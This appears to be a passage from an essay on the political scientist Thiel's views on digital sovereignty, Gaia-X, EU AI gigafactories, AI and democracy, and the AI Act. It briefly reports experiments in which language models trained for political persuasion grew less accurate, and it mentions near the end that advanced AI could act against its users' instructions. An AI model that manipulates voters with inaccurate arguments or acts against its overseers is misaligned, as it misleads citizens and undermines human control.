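Supporters of the term can reply that somebody has to enforce citizens' rights. The Berlin think tank Das Progressive Zentrum (2022) describes the call for digital sovereignty as a response to a feeling that Europe's structures, resources and rights are vulnerable. One of its examples is the Schrems II judgment of 2020, in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection. In that case European authority over data limited surveillance, which makes it a good counterexample to the claim that sovereignty always begins with new points of control.

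In *Take back control?*, Obendiek (2021) wants the EU to back its rules with heavy public investment in infrastructure that reflects human rights, but not to try to catch up by shutting others out. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Digital Sovereignty* likewise presents self-sufficiency as neither possible nor sensible, but holds that having a choice between alternatives reduces dependence. Having that choice is very close to the "exit" that Thiel and Kailitz call for.

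Thiel's republicanism gives these writers a further argument, which he does not discuss in the essay. A public authority that runs on a foreign company's cloud is in the position of the slave with the kindly master, since the company could cut the service or hand over the files. Europeans therefore have a reason to want their own infrastructure. Thiel can answer that a European provider would also be a master. Even so, dependence on the foreign company is a loss of freedom, and keeping politics open does not by itself provide alternative infrastructure.

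Lambach and Monsees (2024), in *Beyond sovereignty as authority*, dispute Thiel's reading of the concept more directly. They examined European policy documents and comments from interested parties on platform governance and semiconductors, and concluded that digital sovereignty is a broad economic, societal and geopolitical project that does not aim at political sovereignty in the old sense or at self-sufficiency. If they are right, what Bodin meant by the word tells us little about how the Commission uses it, which somewhat weakens Thiel's argument from the history of ideas but somewhat strengthens his suspicion about industrial policy.

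*Digital sovereignty* (Falkner, Heidebrecht and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of studies covering nine major areas of EU digital policy. Policy moved towards more control in all nine, but policymakers adopted the language of sovereignty in only some of them. Thiel was right that control was growing. But because it also grew where there was little talk of sovereignty, the word can hardly be the main cause, and giving it up would probably not have stopped the trend.

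### What became of Gaia-X

Gaia-X ran into a problem that a reader of Thiel's essay would not expect. Baur (2026) writes in *European ambitions captured by American clouds* that the project set out to contest the dominance of non-European cloud providers, then let those same providers join. The French cloud company Scaleway left in November 2021. ITPro's *Gaia-X* reports that Scaleway praised the original aims but complained that the project was reinforcing an unbalanced market.

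The interviewee in *Why Europe's Cloud Ambitions Have Failed*, published by the AI Now Institute, defends Gaia-X's open membership because competition rules required it, and wants Europe to relax its competition and state aid law for cloud projects because a few companies already dominate the market. In *Gaia-X is a distraction which should be abandoned*, the software developer Bert Hubert argues that the project is holding back progress towards a European cloud. Gaia-X's organisers replied that they had never planned an "EU cloud". Its defenders point to working results, and All About Industries' *Gaia-X Lives* counts more than 180 use cases across Europe. These include Catena-X and the Mobility Data Space, in which companies exchange data under common rules.

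Thiel does not appear to have published an assessment of these events, so applying his objections to them is an inference. Gaia-X fits his suspicion that industrial policy was part of the project, but it is a poor example of control structures that precede democracy, because it never gained much control. Its standards for sharing data may be useful, but they leave European users about as dependent on American clouds as they were in 2019.

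### Seven gigafactories

European governments have since turned from standards to hardware. Germany hosted a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty on 18 November 2025. In June 2026 the European Commission proposed a regulation to strengthen Europe's cloud and AI ecosystem. The Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) accompanies the proposal. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited companies to bid for contracts to build seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres.

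McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the Commission is offering €10 billion for seven AI gigafactories and hopes to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The total comes to a little over €4 billion per site. Each site would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and together they would more than double the computing power of the EU's existing network of 19 AI data centres. Stan (2026) is more sceptical in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, noting that only about €1 billion of the money is committed and that the chips will still be American.

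The reasons for the plan are serious. McNeil quotes a June 2026 Commission report that found that the EU's five largest cloud providers are all American, and that continued dependence exposes data to access by other countries and puts service continuity at risk. European leaders worry that foreign providers' technology could be "weaponized" against Europeans. The first three of Thiel's four dependencies thus appear in an official document.

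Thiel does not appear to have commented on the gigafactories, so this paragraph applies his objections to a new case. The charge of industrial policy fits well. *Digitale Souveränität*, a report by the German news agency dpa published in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung, names two German companies, Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, among the contenders. Deutsche Telekom also proposed Schengen routing. Still, industrial policy can be good policy, and a bid from a German company doesn't prove German hegemony. The existing data centres are spread from Finland to Spain. Bob Hancké and Angela Garcia Calvo raise a more practical doubt. LSE's *Can Europe achieve digital sovereignty?* (2025) summarises their argument that Europe might do better to invest in future fields of growth than in areas where it already trails the United States and China.

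The call offers little support for Thiel's objection about European integration. The Commission is running it for the whole Union, and the obvious obstacles are money and chips. There is no sign of a dispute over who is sovereign.

His point about sequence needs some adjustment here, because he had in mind control over public communication, where whoever can delete a post can also suppress an opinion. An AI data centre gives officials no access to anyone's messages, but it does give its operator power over who can train and run large AI systems, and at what price. On the test of exit, European developers would gain an alternative to American clouds but remain dependent on American chips. Voice depends on the contracts, in which the Commission could, for example, require operators to reserve capacity for universities and public services or to publish how they allocate it. Most of the money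 is still uncommitted, so European and national parliaments have time to press for such conditions before anyone builds the sites, rather than trying to add democratic control afterwards.

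## AI, democracy and regulation, 2021 to 2026

In his work on artificial intelligence, Thiel asks how citizens can still understand politics and have a say in it once AI is part of everyday life. He has written little about chips or data centres.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für demokratische Partizipation* (2021), Rostalski and Thiel treat democracy as a way of life in which citizens voice their views, argue and change their minds, not simply as state regulation of technology.

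Somebody who lets a software assistant pick her news makes that decision once and no longer deals with the individual choices. Rostalski, a legal scholar, and Thiel fear that people who leave decisions to software in enough areas will stop seeing themselves as in charge of their own lives and then lose interest in public affairs. They offer no evidence that this loss of interest would follow, and people with fewer chores might just as well have more time for politics.

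It is easier to defend their practical demand that people be able to recognise when AI is being used. Developers have long tried to hide the machine, from the Turing test, in which a computer has to pass for a human, to voice assistants. Rostalski and Thiel argue that this is technically unnecessary and that companies and governments do it for economic or political reasons, so the law can address it. They would also like AI to show citizens the alternatives to a political decision, which would make the decision easier to contest.

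### Why distrust worries him more than deepfakes

Thiel's main text on AI, "KI und Demokratie: Entwicklungspfade" ("AI and Democracy: Paths of Development"), appeared in October 2023 in *Künstliche Intelligenz* (Zweig, Otte and colleagues, 2023), an issue of the journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education. The article covers analytical AI, which finds patterns and makes predictions, and generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. Thiel follows the approach of the digital constellation and looks at what people and institutions do with these systems in the public sphere, in government and in political participation.

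The main change in the public sphere is that content has become much easier to produce and alter. This helps people who want to deceive, because many more of them can now make a convincing fake video, and audiences tend to be more impressed by what they see and hear than by what they read. It also leads to more unintended errors, since language models can produce false statements that sound authoritative.

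Thiel takes both problems seriously but doubts that anyone could use them to manipulate a country like Germany on a large scale for long. Germans have a pluralistic media system, broad political education and many alternative channels of communication. A forged video of the chancellor would have to remain believable even after broadcasters and rival parties had challenged it and the chancellor had denied it.

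Thiel is more concerned that people will gradually stop trusting public communication. This can happen even if nobody falls for a fake. If everyone knows that recordings can be forged, a politician can call a genuine recording a forgery, and viewers have less reason to believe either side. He adds an economic cause. When a search engine gives a finished answer instead of a list of links, fewer readers reach the newspaper that did the reporting, and a technology company controls what they see.

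Thiel sounded more worried in March 2024, when he and Kailitz warned in *Generative künstliche Intelligenz und politische Willensbildung* that small, strategic groups would have better chances of subverting the democratic public sphere. They also feared that a few companies would become more powerful gatekeepers than newspaper editors had been, because whoever trains a model also decides what it may output. By June 2025, Thiel had returned to the view that people often overestimate the effect of manipulation, and that AI had so far not fundamentally changed the dynamics of the previous decade, as he wrote in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie*, the slides for a lecture in Mainz.

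Two large sets of experiments published in 2025 suggest that this view needs qualifying. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had almost 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, in conversations that covered 707 political issues. Additional training for persuasion made a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, while tailoring the arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. More than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

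Lin and colleagues, in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, tested chatbots that argued for a candidate before real elections. In a 2024 experiment with some 2,300 Americans, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about ten points.

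These are large effects for a single conversation. But Thiel's claim concerns whole societies, and the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot. A campaign would first have to get undecided voters to talk to one, while its opponents tried to do the same. Tailoring the messages added little, which also supports Thiel, because much of the fear of AI propaganda rests on the idea that a machine can find what will sway each voter.

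The experiments are more troubling in the case of personal assistants, a topic Thiel added to his 2025 lecture. People already talk to these assistants, so whoever runs one doesn't have to win their attention. Thiel asks whether assistants could create "filter bubbles 2.0", in which users have plenty of dialogue but little contact with other people. He leaves the question open because researchers have found little support for the original filter bubble theory and because earlier assistants failed to catch on. By his own republican standard, however, a company's capacity to steer millions of conversations matters even if it goes unused, and the experiments suggest that this capacity is considerable.

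In June 2026 the transparency platform FragDenStaat ran texts by Mario Voigt, the premier of Thuringia, through AI detection software. The Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung then withdrew a guest article by Voigt because FragDenStaat could not verify its quotations from three scholars. In *«Schlechtes Handwerk»* (2026), a news agency report carried by Die Zeit, Thiel called the use of such quotations extremely bad craftsmanship and insisted that politicians must answer for their texts and cannot blame their staff or the AI. But he did not find the case especially dramatic, since the content did not appear to be wrong, and he warned against "Jagdfieber" (hunting fever). A year earlier he had called talk of manipulation a double-edged sword, because suspecting every speech of being machine-made damages trust, even where a politician wrote every word.

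### Government by prediction

Governments use analytical AI because they hope for better decisions. Models could help them plan beyond the next election, react faster and target measures more precisely. This would increase output legitimacy, the acceptance a government earns through the quality of its results. In the 2023 article, Thiel observes that governments keep expanding such systems even though many of the systems have not met expectations.

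His first objection is that predictions from past data tend to repeat past inequalities. One of his examples is predictive policing. If police used to patrol one district more heavily than others, they recorded more offences there. When they follow the predictions of a model trained on those records, they patrol the same district more heavily again, and the additional offences they record appear to confirm the model. Governments also tend to introduce such systems where they want to save money, as in border surveillance and welfare, and the people affected there are often the least able to defend themselves.

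A further problem is accountability. Thiel holds that people in a democracy must be able to understand how the state governs them and to oppose it effectively when it goes wrong. Machine learning makes this difficult because even experts often cannot reconstruct why a system reached its result. The state also depends on private companies to develop and run these systems. In 2025 he called this double opacity, meaning that the method is hard to understand and that property rights keep outsiders from examining it. In a version of the slides for Heidelberg, also titled *Künstliche Intelligenz und Demokratie* (Thiel, 2025), he adds that decisions become harder to access, contest and revise.

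A welfare claimant might receive a letter stopping her benefit because a program has classified her as a fraud risk. The caseworker cannot explain the score, the agency refers her to the supplier, and the supplier treats the model as a trade secret. Thiel and Kailitz describe the political side of this problem in *Analytische künstliche Intelligenz und Repräsentation* (2024). Officials can present a decision as the inevitable result of a calculation, and it becomes unclear whether the software supported their judgement or replaced it.

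Thiel also rejects the view that AI drives out politics. Some critics hold that a state which relies on data submits to a hierarchical logic that leaves no room for self-government. He finds it ironic that these critics attribute so much power to technology, since they underestimate people's ability to turn a technical system into a political issue. In his 2025 slides he cites the organisation AlgorithmWatch and protests in Britain and the Netherlands. He probably means, among others, the 2020 protests by British students that forced the government to drop an algorithm that had set their exam grades.

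The British protest supports Thiel, though it had unusual advantages. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their grades at the same time, could compare them and had parents who vote. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefits fraud, partly on the basis of a risk-scoring algorithm. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but by then many of the families had spent years in debt. Politics had not disappeared in either country, but it helped the Dutch parents very late. This delay is a reason to build ways of contesting a decision into the procedure, as Thiel also wants.

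### Asking citizens or measuring them

Thiel calls his thoughts on participation more speculative than the rest. Governments could use AI to explain their policies, answer questions and summarise large consultations. He sees democratic potential in this but wonders whether it would give citizens real influence or only be a new form of political marketing. In 2023 he found that AI had not yet helped citizens organise themselves in a way comparable to how earlier digital media had helped protest movements.

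He sees firmer evidence for the opposite tendency, in which governments measure what people do instead of asking what they want. Demanding forms of participation have a reputation for being ineffective and unfair, while elections alone don't give people as much say as they expect. Data on behaviour seem to offer an alternative, much as opinion polls once did, because they are expected to cover everyone, including those who never attend a meeting.

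Thiel and Kailitz acknowledge that this promise has some substance. Active participation and media debate favour privileged people, and better data could reveal needs that a government would otherwise miss. But people's behaviour is a poor substitute for their opinions. A city that plans its bus routes from movement data learns where people travel now, but not where they would go if there were a bus, or whether they would rather have the money spent on schools. Citizens also cannot object to a priority that nobody has put to them. Thiel and Kailitz fear that in the long run governments could seek approval through smooth, efficient administration, and that elections would lose their central place.

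In the 2025 lecture, Thiel links the wish to do without politics to DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that Donald Trump set up in January 2025 to cut federal spending and staff. He describes DOGE as an example of populist contempt for the complexity of political decisions and speaks of a "cybernetic fantasy" that combines libertarian and right-wing authoritarian thinking. In the Heidelberg slides, he also presents César Hidalgo's proposal to replace politicians with software agents that would each learn a citizen's preferences and act on them. These agents would reduce the effort direct democracy requires. They would also base the political system on the general decision described in the 2021 paper, by which a person hands over all later choices.

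Thiel lists the Habermas Machine among the possible ways to strengthen deliberation and extend it to more people. Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it in 2024 in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. Members of a small group each write their opinion on a question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members see the statement with the highest predicted support, criticise it and receive a revised version. In experiments with more than 5,700 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time.

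Thiel points out that citizens underuse the opportunities they already have to take part, that some would use new ones much more than others, and that lobbyists could flood the process with messages. People who take part and see no result may end up more frustrated than before. A better mediator solves none of these problems, because in this experiment the experimenter recruits the participants and no parliament has to respond to the statement they agree on.

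For these reasons, he summarises his preference as "Demokratisierung der KI statt KI für Demokratie", democratising AI instead of using AI for democracy. He favours patient experiments with participation, but gives priority to strengthening existing democratic institutions so that they can control and limit the development of AI, with special attention to weak actors. He had already covered the two approaches in separate sessions, "Optimise democracy?" and "Democratise AI?", in his 2024 Erfurt master's seminar, *Intelligente Maschinen, intelligentere Politik* (Thiel, 2024).

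The priority makes sense from a republican point of view. An AI tool for consultations could easily repeat the imbalance of power at the #WirVsVirus hackathon on a larger scale. But the slogan leaves open who should have a vote on what. Citizens could help decide whether a job centre uses a scoring system, but it is harder to see how they would take part in training a language model used around the world. Thiel doesn't work through such cases.

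### His demands and the AI Act

Thiel discusses regulation in a single paragraph at the end of the 2023 article. He thinks it is already clear that AI needs regulation that is sensitive to democracy, whereas in earlier phases of digitalisation many assumed that innovation would benefit society if left alone. He says the proposals of the time concentrated on applications, such as facial recognition and deepfakes, and on data protection and copyright for the data behind AI. He also wants the public to have a say in how AI is developed, applied and deployed. He considers transparency insufficient and calls for institutions that can intervene and uphold public interests and citizens' rights against technical possibilities and economic incentives.

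In 2025 Thiel added that a state that automates its decisions needs more expertise and staff of its own, should avoid long-term dependence on suppliers and should plan beyond short projects. He also wants new ways to fund high-quality journalism, and he warns against relying only on technical remedies such as watermarks in AI-generated content.

The European Union's AI Act was still a draft in October 2023, and Thiel does not mention it in the article. No later comment by him on the Act has been found, though he has spoken publicly about AI regulation. He touched on the subject in an almost hour-long conversation with a local station, according to the University of Erfurt's *Radio interview on artificial intelligence* (2024). An online lecture on 11 June 2026 was to cover what effective regulation could look like, according to its announcement, *Artificial intelligence ring seminar* (Thiel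 and Kolb, 2026). Any assessment of how the Act measures up to his demands is therefore an inference.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, and imposes duties on high-risk uses in areas like policing, border control, welfare and employment. These are largely the areas in which Thiel sees vulnerable people at risk. The Act's focus on applications fits his description of the early proposals, but the final law also has a chapter on general-purpose models, including large language models. It also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, which partly achieves what Rostalski and Thiel wanted in 2021.

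On paper, the Act also lets national authorities order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market, but setting up these authorities has been slow. According to the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, parts of the Act have taken effect in stages since 2024, including the chapter on general-purpose models in summer 2025. But Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming its authorities because its government had collapsed in late 2024.

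The Act does least to meet the demand for co-determination. In the same 2023 issue as Thiel's article, the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier criticised the draft for giving affected people no rights and the public no chance to participate. The final Act lets people complain to an authority and, for many high-risk decisions, demand an explanation. These rights help the welfare claimant after the letter has arrived, but do not give her or anyone else a say in whether the agency should use the program.

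In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the Act as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The duties for high-risk systems had been due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal they could be delayed until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The Commission also wanted to give its AI Office more responsibility for supervising systems built on general-purpose models.

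The proposal has mixed effects by Thiel's criteria. A stronger AI Office could intervene against a large company more effectively than 27 national authorities with few staff. But the delay would leave people in welfare offices and at borders without the Act's main protections for longer, while governments keep buying systems. It is also harder for an agency to abandon a system it has used for two years than to reject one it has not yet bought, which is the kind of dependence Thiel warns about.

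### Social adaptation and catastrophic risk

Thiel ended the 2025 lecture by advising people to take AI seriously without panicking, and to start their analysis with how society adopts AI rather than with technical projections. Much of his work on government supports this approach. A crude risk score harmed Dutch parents because an authority trusted it and faced few checks, and nobody could have predicted the harm from the quality of the algorithm alone.

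The speed of AI development is a problem for this advice. In 2023 Thiel wrote about assistants that chat and select information, and in 2025 about semi-autonomous agents. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Legislators need years to pass a law and set up an authority, so if they wait to see how people use a system, their rules will fit an older one. They have to rely partly on technical projections, even though these are uncertain. Starting from adoption also makes it easy to overlook a system that could do great damage before the public uses it, either in the hands of a few people or inside the company that built it.

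Thiel has taken no known position on such catastrophic risks, or on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. He comes closest in the 2021 paper, where he and Rostalski say that people overestimate AI if they fall for talk of autonomous intelligence and see it as something outside society and potentially superior. This is sensible advice for studying AI and democracy, but it doesn't settle whether people could lose control, because a system that they build, buy and use every day can still act against their instructions.

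There is little other evidence of Thiel's own view. The reading list for his 2024 seminar includes a paper on regulating frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, and another on the democratic control of artificial general intelligence. In June 2025, according to the University of Erfurt, his chair hosted a lecture by the social scientist Max Schnetker, who presented his thesis of longtermism as the "spirit" of digital capitalism. Longtermism, which gives great weight to the distant future, has influenced much of the debate about catastrophic risk. Assigning the papers and hosting the lecture do not show that Thiel agrees with them. His call for institutions that can act against technical possibilities and economic incentives would also apply to dangerous models, but he does not seem to have made that connection.
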